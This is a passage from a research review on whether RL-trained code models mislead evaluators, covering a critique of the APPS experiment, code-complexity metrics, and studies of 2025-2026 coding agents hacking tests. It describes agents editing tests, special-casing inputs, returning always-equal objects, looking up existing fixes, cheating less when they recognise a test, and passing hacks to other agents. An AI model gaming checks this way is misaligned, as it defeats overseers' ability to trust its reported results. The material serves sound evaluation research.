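The critique is much more tentative about programming. Besides the 384-token output limit, Chandna and colleagues report that the experiment's code cut off many problem statements, about 35% according to their summary and roughly 30% according to a more detailed check later in the post. They also note that some human-written solutions are longer than the output limit, so the model could not have reproduced them in full. In their test, the initial model solved 35% of the problems, similar to the figure in the original study.

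The researchers did not repeat the programming training, and they ran no human study on either task. They say they would be somewhat surprised if the cut-off text explained most of the programming effect.

The full-test control supports that judgment. If the control used the same limits on prompts and outputs, those limits alone cannot explain why it misled evaluators much less than the model trained on the simple-test reward. The limits could still have made the effect larger, for example by encouraging dense code that evaluators gave up reading. The programming result is therefore considerably stronger than the question-answering result, but the cause of the messy code remains uncertain.

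### How well the reply holds up

The LessWrong post includes a reply from the original researchers that the conference version leaves out. They argue that flawed supervision was the point of the experiment. They wanted to know whether a model trained on an imperfect reward would mislead people, and they did not prompt the model to deceive or explicitly reward deception.

This is a good answer for programming, where the paper discloses the two-test reward and explains the reasons for it. It works less well for question answering. The researchers say that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long text, but the evaluators in their own study had three minutes with the passage. Chandna and colleagues add that judges in the earlier work behind this design had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations. Shortening the story for the model being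 trained also removes information it needs to answer correctly, whoever supervises it, so this is not a case of flawed supervision.

The critics also complain that the paper never mentions these choices. An appendix table in Wen and colleagues does list the reward model's inputs, and the story is not among them, but few readers would notice the omission or realise how much it matters.

The researchers also reply that cutting off text is common in popular training software, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long texts. This is partly true. Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, lowered the limit on training prompts from 1,024 to 768 tokens after running out of memory on APPS problems. But even the lower limit is twice the one in the disputed experiment. Cutting off text can also do harm even if it is common. A developer who knew that a third of the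 problem statements were incomplete would probably filter those problems out, which takes no extra memory.

Finally, they say that intent is a spectrum, and call their work a "model organism", meaning a system built to exhibit a problem so that others can study it. This description is reasonable, but it claims less than the original paper did. That paper criticised earlier studies for producing misleading behaviour by non-standard methods, and said that its own results emerged from "standard, innocuous practices". A model organism shows that a failure is possible under certain conditions, but not that ordinary training produces it, and the size of the effect may not carry over.

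### Before and after: what others have measured

No one appears to have repeated the APPS human study with the limits removed. The only measurements of how readable a model's code is before and after reinforcement learning seem to be the original experiment's figures for wrong programs. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve the quality of model-written code, and only 70 measured any aspect of quality besides the one they were trying to improve.

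Kadam's review describes two ways in which reinforcement learning can make a model's answers longer, and notes that nobody has directly studied how either affects code quality. Reward models trained on human preferences tend to favour long responses. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt, has a bias that lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. A tight output limit has the opposite effect, so the same kind of training might produce cramped code in one set-up and bloated code in another, and either can be hard to review.

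Zhang's experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of weak tests on code, because its paired models differed only in whether their reward came from a few weak tests or about a hundred stronger ones per task. The weak tests gave 8.4 percentage points more reward, but the models trained on them did only 0.2 points worse on new problems. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reported a more dramatic effect, a sudden drop in accuracy midway through training when the data included problems whose weak tests accepted wrong programs. Neither result shows whether the code became harder to read. In two of Zhang's three model families, wrong programs that passed the weak tests were 24 to 29 tokens longer than correct ones, which would fit with extra branches. But this compares programs from the same models, not programs from before and after training.

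Other studies measure properties related to readability, such as whether a program is valid Python. In the answers saved from Fetanat's original training runs, 0.39% of the untrained model's programs were invalid, compared with 0.42% for both the version trained on tests and the version trained on a judge's verdicts. So training did not damage the syntax at first, and the large number of invalid programs appeared only when Fetanat generated answers again later. The version trained on tests is also weak evidence, because the program that ran the tests was faulty and gave credit to wrong answers.

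*Option-GRPO* (Kadam, 2026) trained the same base model in two ways to use unfamiliar programming libraries. A method that built programs from reusable patterns produced code 27% shorter than ordinary GRPO did. So the training method can substantially change the length of the code, but comparing two trained models does not show which one changed more from the base model. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) tracked response length during training on mathematics, science questions and code. However, response length is a poor measure of readability, because a response may contain a lot of explanation and very little code.

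### An experiment that would separate the causes

Fluri later co-wrote *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which argues that researchers doing this kind of work overinterpret what models do, partly because they run too few experiments that change a suspected cause. Running such experiments on the messy code would take fairly few resources.

Some checks need no training, because both the initial and the trained model are available for download. Researchers could generate programs from each on the same problems and compare the correct programs as well as the wrong ones. If helper functions disappeared mainly where solutions are long, that would point to the output limit. If complexity rose mainly where the problem statements are long, the missing text would seem a more important cause than it does now. Researchers could also generate many programs from the initial model and keep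 only those that pass the two easiest tests. If these programs are already as messy as the trained model's, selection for passing easy tests is enough to explain the change.

A decisive test would repeat the training while varying three settings: an output limit of 384 or 2,048 tokens, cut-off or complete problem statements, and the simple-test or full-test reward. Running each of the eight combinations three times would show how much the results vary by chance. These 24 runs would be a substantial job for a university group but a small one for a company. Each run should take less compute than those of Chandna and colleagues, since programming problems are much shorter than 5,000-token stories. If the code stays readable whenever the output limit is high, the original finding was mostly an artefact of the limit. If the code becomes messy under the simple-test reward whatever the other two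 settings, developers who train on weak tests should expect the same.

Adding a reward model trained on reviewers' verdicts would directly test whether human approval favours tangled code. The original study collected only about 500 verdicts in its main comparison, so researchers would first have to collect many more.

None of this would show how much the messy code contributed to the evaluators' mistakes. To test that, researchers could rewrite the trained model's wrong programs with clear names and helper functions, keeping every bug. Reviewers would then judge either the original or the rewritten version of each program, without knowing which they had. If they catch many more bugs in the rewritten versions, the messy code itself contributed to the mistakes; otherwise, the evaluators were misled mainly because the programs passed their tests.

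## How are readability and complexity measured, and do the measures track difficulty?

Wen and colleagues judged the trained model's code less readable partly because it had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity. Software can calculate both measures without a human reader, but they matter to a reviewer only if code that scores worse takes longer to understand or leads to more mistakes. In tests on several hundred short pieces of code, readers tended to take longer over code that was long or deeply nested, but no measure reliably predicted whether a particular person would understand a particular piece.

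### Lines, symbols and helper functions

The simplest measures are the number of lines, usually excluding blank lines and comments, and the number of helper functions, which roughly indicates how far a program is divided into parts that a reader can check separately. Both are crude. A program may be short because its author crammed a lot into each line, and a program with many helper functions may be hard to follow if the reader has to jump between all of them to understand one calculation.

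Halstead's measures count symbols instead of lines. Operators are symbols that do something, such as `%` or `==`, and operands are the things they act on, such as `year` or `4`. Halstead volume and Halstead difficulty (the latter in the form that *CVeDRL* uses) are

$$V = N \log_2 \eta \qquad\qquad D = \frac{\eta_1}{2} \times \frac{N_2}{\eta_2}$$

Here *N* is the total number of symbols and *η* is the number of distinct symbols. *η*₁ and *η*₂ are the numbers of distinct operators and operands, and *N*₂ is the total number of operands. In the leap-year function, the faulty condition, `year % 4 == 0`, has five symbols, all different, so its volume is 5 × log₂ 5, or about 11.6, and its difficulty is 1. The correct condition, `year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`, has a volume of 56.5 and a difficulty of 4.5, not counting the brackets.

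The wrong version scores as much simpler because it leaves out a real calendar rule. Some complexity comes from the problem itself, so scores are only comparable between programs that do the same thing. Two wrong programs for the same problem may not be comparable, since each may leave out something different.

Code size seems somewhat related to difficulty. In *Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*, Peitek, Apel and colleagues showed 16 short Java programs to 19 students in a brain scanner. The students had up to 60 seconds to work out what each program would print. They got 72% right and took 32 seconds on average. The scanner recorded activity in the brain's default mode network, which tends to be less active when a person concentrates on something hard.

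The table gives the rank correlations (Kendall's τ). A value of 1 means that two measures put the programs in the same order, −1 means they put them in the opposite order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. DepDegree, the data-flow measure, counts how often one part of the code depends on a value set in another.

| Measure of the code | Correct answers | Time taken | Activity in one default-mode area | Students' own rating of complexity |
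|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | −0.46 | 0.22 | −0.39 | 0.16 |
| Halstead | −0.45 | 0.24 | −0.42 | 0.20 |
| Data flow | −0.41 | 0.26 | −0.29 | 0.16 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | −0.09 | 0.06 | 0.04 | −0.07 |

If each program counts as one data point, correlations weaker than about 0.36 could easily arise by chance. The first three measures correlate more strongly than that with correct answers, but none correlates that strongly with time. The students' own complexity ratings, which they gave after the scan by sorting the programs into piles, predicted correct answers better than any of these measures, with a correlation of −0.77.

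### Cyclomatic complexity

Thomas McCabe introduced cyclomatic complexity in 1976. It treats a function as a flow chart, with *N* boxes and *E* arrows between them, and the score is

$$M = E - N + 2$$

When every decision has two outcomes, this is the same as the number of decisions plus one. Here are two correct versions of the leap-year function:

```python
def is_leap_nested(year):
    if year % 4 == 0:
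        if year % 100 == 0:
            if year % 400 == 0:
                return True
            return False
        return True
    return False

def is_leap_early(year):
    if year % 400 == 0:
        return True
    if year % 100 == 0:
        return False
    if year % 4 == 0:
        return True
    return False
```

The flow chart of `is_leap_early` has eight boxes, made up of three conditions, four return statements and an exit. Two arrows leave each condition and one leaves each return statement, for a total of ten. The complexity is therefore 10 − 8 + 2 = 4. The nested version also has three decisions, so it scores 4 too. The one-line version with `and` and `or` scores either 1 or 3, depending on whether the tool counts those operators as decisions.

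The measure has a clear meaning for testing, since a tester needs up to that many tests to exercise every independent path. For `is_leap_early`, the years 2000, 1900, 2024 and 2023 cover them all. It is much less certain how well the measure reflects the effort of reading. In the brain-scanning study, it had practically no relationship with anything measured. Two of the study's programs were 17 lines long. One checked for a hurricane and had a complexity of 7, and every student solved it, in 21.5 seconds on average. The other averaged an array and had a complexity of only 3, but just 47% of students solved it, and it took them 49 seconds.

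Peitek and colleagues suggest this is because someone who wants to know what a program prints for one input has to follow only one path. In the hurricane program, the students could skip some of the conditions once they had the answer. A reviewer has to consider the other paths too, so the study may understate how much branches matter in code review. But an older result suggests the opposite. Kasto and colleagues found that in an introductory Java exam, cyclomatic complexity correlated with students' success at tracing code by hand, but not with their success at explaining in plain English what the code did, as Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) recount in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*.

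Where a study finds that cyclomatic complexity predicts difficulty, the real cause may be length, because longer functions tend to have more branches. Even among the 16 short programs in the scanner study, the correlation between line count and cyclomatic complexity was 0.57. A rough calculation from the published coefficients puts the partial correlation between complexity and correct answers, with length held fixed, at +0.24. If anything, programs with more branches were easier than others of the same length, but 16 programs are far too few to be confident of that.

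None of these programs had a complexity score above 8. SonarQube, a popular tool for checking code, warns about functions that score above 10. The study therefore cannot show whether a function with 24 paths is hard to read, though it very likely is.

### Cognitive complexity

SonarSource, the company behind SonarQube, introduced cognitive complexity in 2017 to make up for some of these weaknesses. The score goes up by one for each break in the straight-line flow of the code, such as a loop or a condition, and by a further one for each level of nesting around it. For conditions and loops this gives

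$$C = \sum_i (1 + d_i)$$

where *dᵢ* is the number of structures that enclose structure *i*. A sequence of logical operators or a recursive call adds one without the nesting charge. A `switch` statement adds one however many cases it has, whereas cyclomatic complexity goes up with every case.

In `is_leap_nested`, the conditions add 1, 2 and 3, for a total of 6. In `is_leap_early`, each condition adds 1, for a total of 3. Most programmers would probably find the second easier to follow. At the innermost line of the nested version, a reader has to remember three conditions, while the early returns let them dismiss one case at a time.

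Muñoz Barón and colleagues tested cognitive complexity on data from other researchers' experiments on how well people understand code. They found ten experiments with usable data and calculated the measure for all 427 pieces of code. The data included about 24,000 evaluations by students and professional programmers.

| What the experiments recorded | Average correlation with cognitive complexity | Range | Experiments | Pieces of code |
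|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to understand | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 | 9 | 327 |
| Correct answers | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 | 6 | 269 |
| Readers' ratings of ease | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 | 4 | 203 |
| Time and errors combined | 0.40 | −0.10 to 0.68 | 6 | 269 |
| Brain activity | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 | 1 | 12 |

The correlation of 0.54 with average reading time is the best evidence that any of these measures reflects difficulty. The score accounts for about 29% of the variance in that time. However, none of these correlations is adjusted for length. Longer code takes longer to read and usually has more conditions, so part of the 0.54 probably comes from length. In the brain-scanning study, cognitive complexity did somewhat better than cyclomatic complexity, but its correlation with brain activity was small at best.

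Muñoz Barón and colleagues point out that people can make up for difficult code by spending more time on it, which may explain the weak result for correct answers. But the evaluators in the APPS study used nearly all of their ten minutes per program, so code that needed more time could well have led to more mistakes.

The experiments also differ from code review. In most of them, participants worked out a program's output, answered questions about it or rated it. Participants looked for a bug in only one experiment, which had 72 professional programmers and six pieces of code, and the data covered how long they took. In seven of the ten experiments, no piece of code had a cognitive complexity above 10.

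### Differences between readers

*Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) tested many more measures, 121 in total, and found almost no link between them and understanding. Of these measures, 105 described the code, 11 its documentation and 5 the developer's experience. The researchers chose 50 methods of about 30 to 70 lines from ten Java systems and asked 63 people to study up to eight each. About 60% of the participants were Bachelor's students, and 13 were professional developers. Participants could look at related code and search the web. When they clicked a button to say that they understood a method, the method disappeared and they answered three questions, about the meaning of a name, a call to another part of the system and the use of an outside component.

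None of the 121 measures captured understanding across 444 attempts. Muñoz Barón and colleagues report that only one had even a weak correlation with time (0.11), and that the strongest correlation with ratings was −0.13. Combining the measures in statistical models improved the predictions, but Scalabrino and colleagues still consider the predictions far too inaccurate for practical use. Trockman and colleagues reanalysed an earlier version of the data and found small but statistically significant correlations.

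Much of the gap between these figures and the correlation of 0.54 probably comes from averaging. Muñoz Barón and colleagues averaged over all the readers of a piece of code before calculating a correlation, while Scalabrino and colleagues used individual attempts, which also reflect each reader's speed and experience. If differences between pieces of code accounted for a fifth of the variation in individual reading times, a correlation of 0.54 with the true average time would shrink to about 0.24 for individual times. Scalabrino and colleagues found that scores varied slightly more between people reading the same method than between methods read by the same person. A measure may therefore give a fair idea of how long a typical reader will need but be of little use for predicting how one reviewer will do.

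In the same study, participants claimed to understand the method in about 69% of attempts. In nearly three in ten of those cases, or roughly 20% of all attempts, they then got fewer than two of the three questions right. This is worrying for code review because a reviewer who mistakenly believes they have understood some code has no particular reason to keep testing it. The students in the scanner were much better at judging difficulty, but they compared programs after attempting all of them, whereas a reviewer usually has to judge a single program.

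Newer work has not found a better measure. *A Replicated Study on Factors Affecting Software Understandability* repeated an experiment that had found correlations between some properties of code and how well people understood it. The replication used the same code but tested Bachelor's instead of Master's students, in another country, and the correlations did not reappear. De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro (2025), in *Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction*, attribute the poor record of models that try to predict difficulty directly to noise in the human data. They instead predict which of two pieces of code is easier to understand. This comparison is also more useful for checking whether training made a model's code harder to read.

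### The maintainability index and other combined scores

The maintainability index puts several measures into one number from 0 to 100, where higher means easier to maintain. In the version that *CVeDRL* gives, it is

$$\mathrm{MI} = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{100}{171}\Big(171 - 5.2\ln V - 0.23\,G - 16.2\ln L + 50\sin\sqrt{2.4\,C}\Big)\right)$$

where *V* is Halstead volume, *G* cyclomatic complexity, *L* the number of lines and *C* the percentage of comment lines.

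The formula depends mostly on length. Doubling the number of lines subtracts 16.2 × ln 2, or 11.2, inside the large brackets. Each additional decision subtracts only 0.23, so doubling the length subtracts as much as adding 49 decisions. If the volume also doubles, as it normally would, the effect equals that of adding 64 decisions.

If *C* is a fraction between 0 and 1, the comment term rises steadily from 0 to 50. If *C* is a percentage, as the definition suggests, the term goes up and down as *C* increases. It then adds 50 for a program with 1% comments and subtracts 50 for one with 9%, a difference of 58 points in the final index. Comparing two published values therefore requires knowing how each tool handles comments.

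Archibald and Thijssen (2026), in *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics*, weight similar ingredients very differently. One part of their readability score is structural simplicity:

$$SS = 1 - \left(0.5\,\frac{cc}{20} + 0.3\,\frac{nd}{8} + 0.2\,\frac{fl}{200}\right)$$

Here *cc* is cyclomatic complexity, *nd* is the depth of nesting, *fl* is the length of the function in lines, and each fraction is capped at 1. One extra decision lowers structural simplicity by 0.025, more than lengthening the function from 20 lines to 40 does. A function of 100 lines and complexity 5 therefore has better structural simplicity than one of 25 lines and complexity 15 at the same depth of nesting, but the shorter function will normally have the better maintainability index. If a paper reports only one combined score, its conclusion may depend on the weights.

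### Scores learned from people's ratings

None of these formulas measures whether names make sense. Archibald and Thijssen give two versions of a function that finds the largest number in an array. Both have one loop and one condition, so their cyclomatic complexity is 3. The first uses variable names like `max` and `arr`, while the second uses `iVar2` and `param_1`, as in decompiled code. Most people would find the second much harder to read.

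Learned readability models try to include such things. Scalabrino (2018) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers measure features of the code, such as the length of its lines, and train a classifier to separate code that people call readable from code that they don't. In its simplest form, such a classifier calculates

$$P(\text{readable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_kx_k)}}$$

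where the *x*'s are the features and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Buse and Weimer built an early model from the ratings that 120 people gave to 100 small pieces of code. Their features were mainly structural, such as the numbers of loops, operators, blank lines and comments. Scalabrino and co-workers later added features of the wording, for instance how specific the names are and whether the comments agree with the code. They evaluated their model on the older data and on 200 more pieces of Java code rated by nine developers. Combining both kinds of feature predicted the ratings more accurately.

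These models predict whether people find code readable, not whether they understand it. Scalabrino and colleagues give the example of four short lines that fetch a cookie and add it to a web request. The names are clear, and any readability model would rate the code highly. But a developer who doesn't know the library can't tell what happens if there is no cookie, which a reviewer needs to know.

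The same caution applies to comparisons between models and people. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) found that model-written code had readability scores similar to, and often slightly better than, those of human-written code for the same tasks. That is decent evidence that the code looks tidy, but it does not show that a reviewer would find its bugs as easily. Researchers also still use simple proxies for readability. *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* (2026) uses comment density, naming conventions and cyclomatic complexity, though it notes that there is no agreement on which factors matter.

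### Ratings by language models

Developers can also ask a language model to rate code, say from 1 to 5, or to choose the more readable of two programs. Such a judge can in principle weigh names, comments and structure together, which no formula does well. But model judges are known to have a length bias, meaning they tend to score longer answers higher even when they are no better. Kadam reports in a review that this bias distorts the verdicts of model judges in general, and warns that it matters for readability scores. The evidence does not come from studies of code quality, so the size of the bias for code is unknown.

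Length bias would be a particular problem here because length is one of the few properties that seem to make code harder for people to read. A judge that scores long programs higher could favour padded code over a concise version that a reviewer would read faster. Comments complicate the problem because they add length but often help the reader. A simple check is to give the judge pairs of programs that differ only in useless padding, such as unused variables, and count how often it picks the longer one, which an unbiased judge should rarely do.

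Model judges also disagree with other automatic measures. Kadam had models repeatedly revise their code to remove warnings from a static analyser, a tool that checks code without running it. The number of warnings fell, but a model judge rated the revised code lower for every model tested. Without human readers, the study cannot show whether the judge or the analyser was more accurate.

A model's own difficulties are not a safe guide to what people find hard either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked language models whether a program's stated output was right for a given input, then used traditional complexity measures to predict which cases the models would get right. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the traditional measures scored 0.63, while predictors trained on the models' own results scored 0.86. So the traditional measures miss most of what makes code hard for a model.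 They may also miss much of what makes it hard for people, so the result doesn't prove that models and people struggle with different code.

### Erosion and verbosity

The measures so far describe a single version of a program. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, wanted to follow how a codebase changes as a coding agent keeps extending it. They considered the maintainability index too broad for this, and cyclomatic and cognitive complexity each too narrow. Agents often add new logic to a function that is already complicated, so the first of their two scores, erosion, measures how concentrated the complexity is. Each function *f* has a complexity mass, and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a cyclomatic complexity (*CC*) above 10:

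$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f)\sqrt{SLOC(f)} \qquad\qquad \text{Erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,CC(f)>10}\text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f}\text{mass}(f)}$$

*SLOC* is the number of source lines, and the square root keeps length from dominating the result. The limit of 10 comes from Radon, a tool that analyses Python code.

Suppose a small codebase consists of one function with 120 lines and 23 decisions. Its complexity is 24, so all of the mass is above the limit and erosion is 1. Someone then splits it into three functions with 8, 8 and 7 decisions. Their complexities are 9, 9 and 8, so erosion falls to 0, although all 23 decisions are still there. The sum of the complexities rises from 24 to 26, because each function adds one. If each new function has 41 lines, the total mass still drops from about 263 to 166, because each function's complexity is multiplied by the square root of its own, smaller line count.

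This split helps a reviewer if each new function does one clear job, because the reviewer can then check the three separately. In that case, the lower score reflects code that is easier to review. But if the functions pass a dozen variables back and forth, the reviewer still has to hold everything in mind at once, and also has to jump between functions. In *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026) gave coding agents feedback on complexity. They also warn that splitting functions can lower erosion without simplifying the code, so they compared erosion again after merging functions that the code called only once back into their callers.

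Because the limit is fixed, a small change to each function can also change erosion a lot. If every function in a codebase has a complexity of 11, erosion is 1, and removing one decision from each lowers it to 0. The total number of decisions is therefore worth reporting alongside erosion.

The second score, verbosity, is the share of lines that are either wasteful or copied:

$$\text{Verbosity} = \frac{\left|\,\text{flagged lines} \cup \text{duplicated lines}\,\right|}{\text{all lines}}$$

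A line with both faults counts once. A line is flagged if it matches any of 137 patterns, such as an unnecessary check for an empty list. Orlanski and colleagues drew the patterns from cases they had seen, accepted good practice and complaints on social media, so the score partly reflects programmers' current dislikes. Both scores were about twice as high for agents' code as for human-written projects. This comparison shows that the two kinds of code differ, but it does not test whether people find code with high scores harder to understand.

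### The two measures in the APPS study

Wen and colleagues call the number of helper functions "modularity" and cite McCabe for cyclomatic complexity. They do not say which tool they used, whether they averaged over functions or computed one figure for the whole program, or how they treated code outside any function. Whether the two measures are separate evidence can depend on these details.

The initial model's program for the problem with 1s and −1s shows why. Its helper function, `check`, has three decisions, so its complexity is 4 (counting an `and` as part of its condition). The code outside the function has one loop, so its complexity is 2. The second column of numbers is for the same program with the body of `check` pasted into the loop and nothing else changed.

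| How the tool reports complexity | With the helper function | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two parts | 3 | 5 |
| Highest of the two parts | 4 | 5 |
| Sum of the two parts | 6 | 5 |
| Functions only | 4 | No score |

If Wen and colleagues scored each program by the average or highest complexity of its parts, their two findings, fewer helper functions and higher complexity, could largely reflect the same change. If they summed the parts' scores, losing helper functions would slightly lower complexity, so the rise they report would be independent evidence of more branches. That rise might come from longer programs, though, and they give no figures for length. A tool that scores only functions would skip every program that has none, which could leave out much of the trained model's code.

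Counting the decisions and lines in whole programs from the two public models would settle this. Cognitive complexity would be worth measuring too, because it accounts for nesting, which has better support as a predictor of difficulty than the number of paths. The evaluators' trouble reading the hand-picked cases is more direct evidence than either published measure that some of the code was hard to read.

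## How do coding models of 2025 and 2026 hack tests?

The coding agents of 2025 and 2026 have many more ways to raise their reward than the model in the APPS study, which could do so only through the program it wrote. An agent works in a copy of a real codebase, where it can run commands, edit almost any file and sometimes search the web. Training usually rewards it if the project's tests pass at the end. Besides writing a correct fix, it can pass the tests by changing them or by finding a fix that somebody else has already written.

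### Shortcuts inside a repository

The Qwen Team used an automated reviewer to check the logs of its own model Qwen-Turbo on repair tasks from its training data. *The Verification Horizon* sorts the suspicious behaviour into seven classes, and one attempt can fall into several of them. Of all attempts, 60.0% passed the tests.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate | What a reviewer sees in the submitted change |
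|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% | Branches on test inputs, file names or expected strings |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% | Nothing unusual |
| Patching with the grader in mind | 8.8% | 56.4% | Usually nothing, perhaps a test edit with no clear reason |
| Changing the test setup | 8.3% | 41.5% | Edits to test settings, dependency versions, timeouts or the selection of tests |
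| Looking up the fix on the web | 7.0% | 61.7% | Nothing unusual |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% | A normal-looking fix, possibly identical to the project's own |
| Changing the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% | Weaker checks, new expected outputs, tests marked to skip |

Someone who reads only the submitted change cannot tell that the agent looked up the answer. The code may also be good, since the project's maintainers wrote it. Looking up the answer still harms training and benchmarks, because the score no longer shows whether the agent can fix a bug by itself. It also won't help the agent with a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

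These are classes of risky behaviour, and some of the attempts in them were probably innocent. In one attempt classed as changing the tests, the agent added a file to the test directory to reproduce a bug. In another, classed as fitting the visible tests, the agent added a branch to a date library for users who had changed the default conversion factors, because the tests expected different results with the defaults. Many reviewers would accept that branch as a sensible feature. The share of attempts that actually hacked the visible tests is therefore probably well below 30%.

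Retrieving a solution is the only behaviour in the table that is clearly associated with success. Attempts that changed the tests or their setup passed less often than average. The Qwen Team attributes this to its precautions, which include deleting later commits from the project history and cutting off network access when a task does not need it. Agents may also tamper mostly when they are stuck, which would lower the pass rate of these attempts regardless of how well tampering works.

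The team then trained Qwen-Turbo with a monitor that read each log and reduced the reward for shortcuts. On three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed with the help of a shortcut averaged 28.6% without the monitor and 0.6% with it. The share that passed without a shortcut rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The overall pass rate, the sum of these shares, fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a developer who looked only at that rate would have picked the model that relied more on shortcuts. However, the same monitor was used for both the penalty and the measurement, so a passing attempt with a shortcut it missed was counted as passing without one.

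Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found a similar effect when it reran benchmarks and restricted the models' access to known fixes. In one comparison, the pass rate of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 fell from 91.2% to 82.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro. Newer models generally had larger drops than older ones, although OpenAI's models did not show this pattern.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

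Reviewing a log requires judging what counts as a shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids most of this difficulty by altering tests so that they contradict the task description. In the leap-year example, the description would still give the Gregorian rule, but a test would require `is_leap(2024)` to be false. The agent is told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that is wrong. If it passes the altered tests anyway, it has almost certainly broken those instructions.

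The benchmark has two versions of each task. One changes a single expected answer. The other keeps the original test and adds a contradictory one, so no ordinary function can pass both. On repository tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the first version and 54% of the second. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the second version, and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of short, self-contained puzzles with one changed answer, but the agents had fewer tools there, so the type of task may not explain the whole difference.

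The models also differed in how they cheated on the contradictory repository tasks. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which a reviewer can see at once in the list of changed files. GPT-5 and o3 edited tests too, but they also wrote special cases for them, returned objects that compare as equal to anything, or recorded earlier calls so that the same input could give different answers. These other methods leave odd code behind, such as a custom comparison or a call counter in a function that doesn't need one.

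Small changes to the set-up greatly changed how often models cheated. On the puzzles, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loosely worded prompt and 1% under the strictest one. On repository tasks, the same change in prompt lowered its rate only from 66% to 54%. When agents could stop and flag a faulty task for a human, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Opus 4.1's fell much less. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered scores on the normal tasks. Making the test files read-only lowered those scores less and stopped agents from editing the tests, but it did not stop them from special-casing.

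Anthropic reports a similar measurement in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. According to *Section 4a*, a guide to the card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), that model hacked 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the prompt included an instruction not to. The rates for the older Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. AllThings.How, a technology site, gives 45% and 12.5% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 therefore hacked about as often as Opus 4.6 without the instruction, but much less often with it.

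Low cheating rates are harder to interpret for the newest models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports average rates of about 10% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5 on tasks designed to tempt models into cheating. But on one of these tasks, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. The post calls its findings very tentative. If they hold up, a model that recognises a test without being told may also cheat less in the test than in real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on models that reason about how they will be graded, and cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

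### Hacks that spread from one agent to another

Agents increasingly work in teams and build on each other's code, so a hack that one model learned in training can spread to models that never had that training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open models on hard programming problems with a test program that was easy to fool. In one version of the experiment, the models first read documents describing the test program's weaknesses, then learned to exploit them, often without mentioning this in their written reasoning.

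The researchers then gave other models ten example programs that one of the trained models had written for other problems. When the hack was in a test configuration file, Claude Opus 4.7 used it in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. A cruder hack that ended the test run early spread much less, reaching 19% for Opus 4.7. Hu and colleagues suggest that the configuration file looks like ordinary test infrastructure, while the early exit has no apparent connection with the task. A human reviewer might well be misled in the same way. When a series of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents passed the cruder hack along on hard problems, they also added more justifications for it, and more persuasive ones.

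*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with problems like those in ImpossibleBench, where correct code fails a faulty test and the instructions forbid cheating. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Among agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat reduced cheating but didn't stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them (34%) still cheated.

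Agents also cheated without a teammate's example. When single agents read a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and no such sentence. The sentence accurately describes how most automatic rewards work.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. The same model cheated about 30% of the time in peralice's tests, so this result may not carry over to other kinds of task. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

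### Partial solutions need a different measurement

These figures all cover overt hacks, in which the agent breaks an instruction or gets its answer by a forbidden route. The misleading programs in the APPS study did neither. They were partial solutions, which log monitors and impossible tests are not designed to find. If an agent wrote a leap-year function that checked only `year % 4 == 0`, its log would show it reading the task, writing the function and running the tests. In ImpossibleBench, that function returns true for 2024 and fails the altered test, just as a correct function does, so the agent counts as honest. A model could therefore get a perfect score on ImpossibleBench and still write many programs like those in the APPS study.

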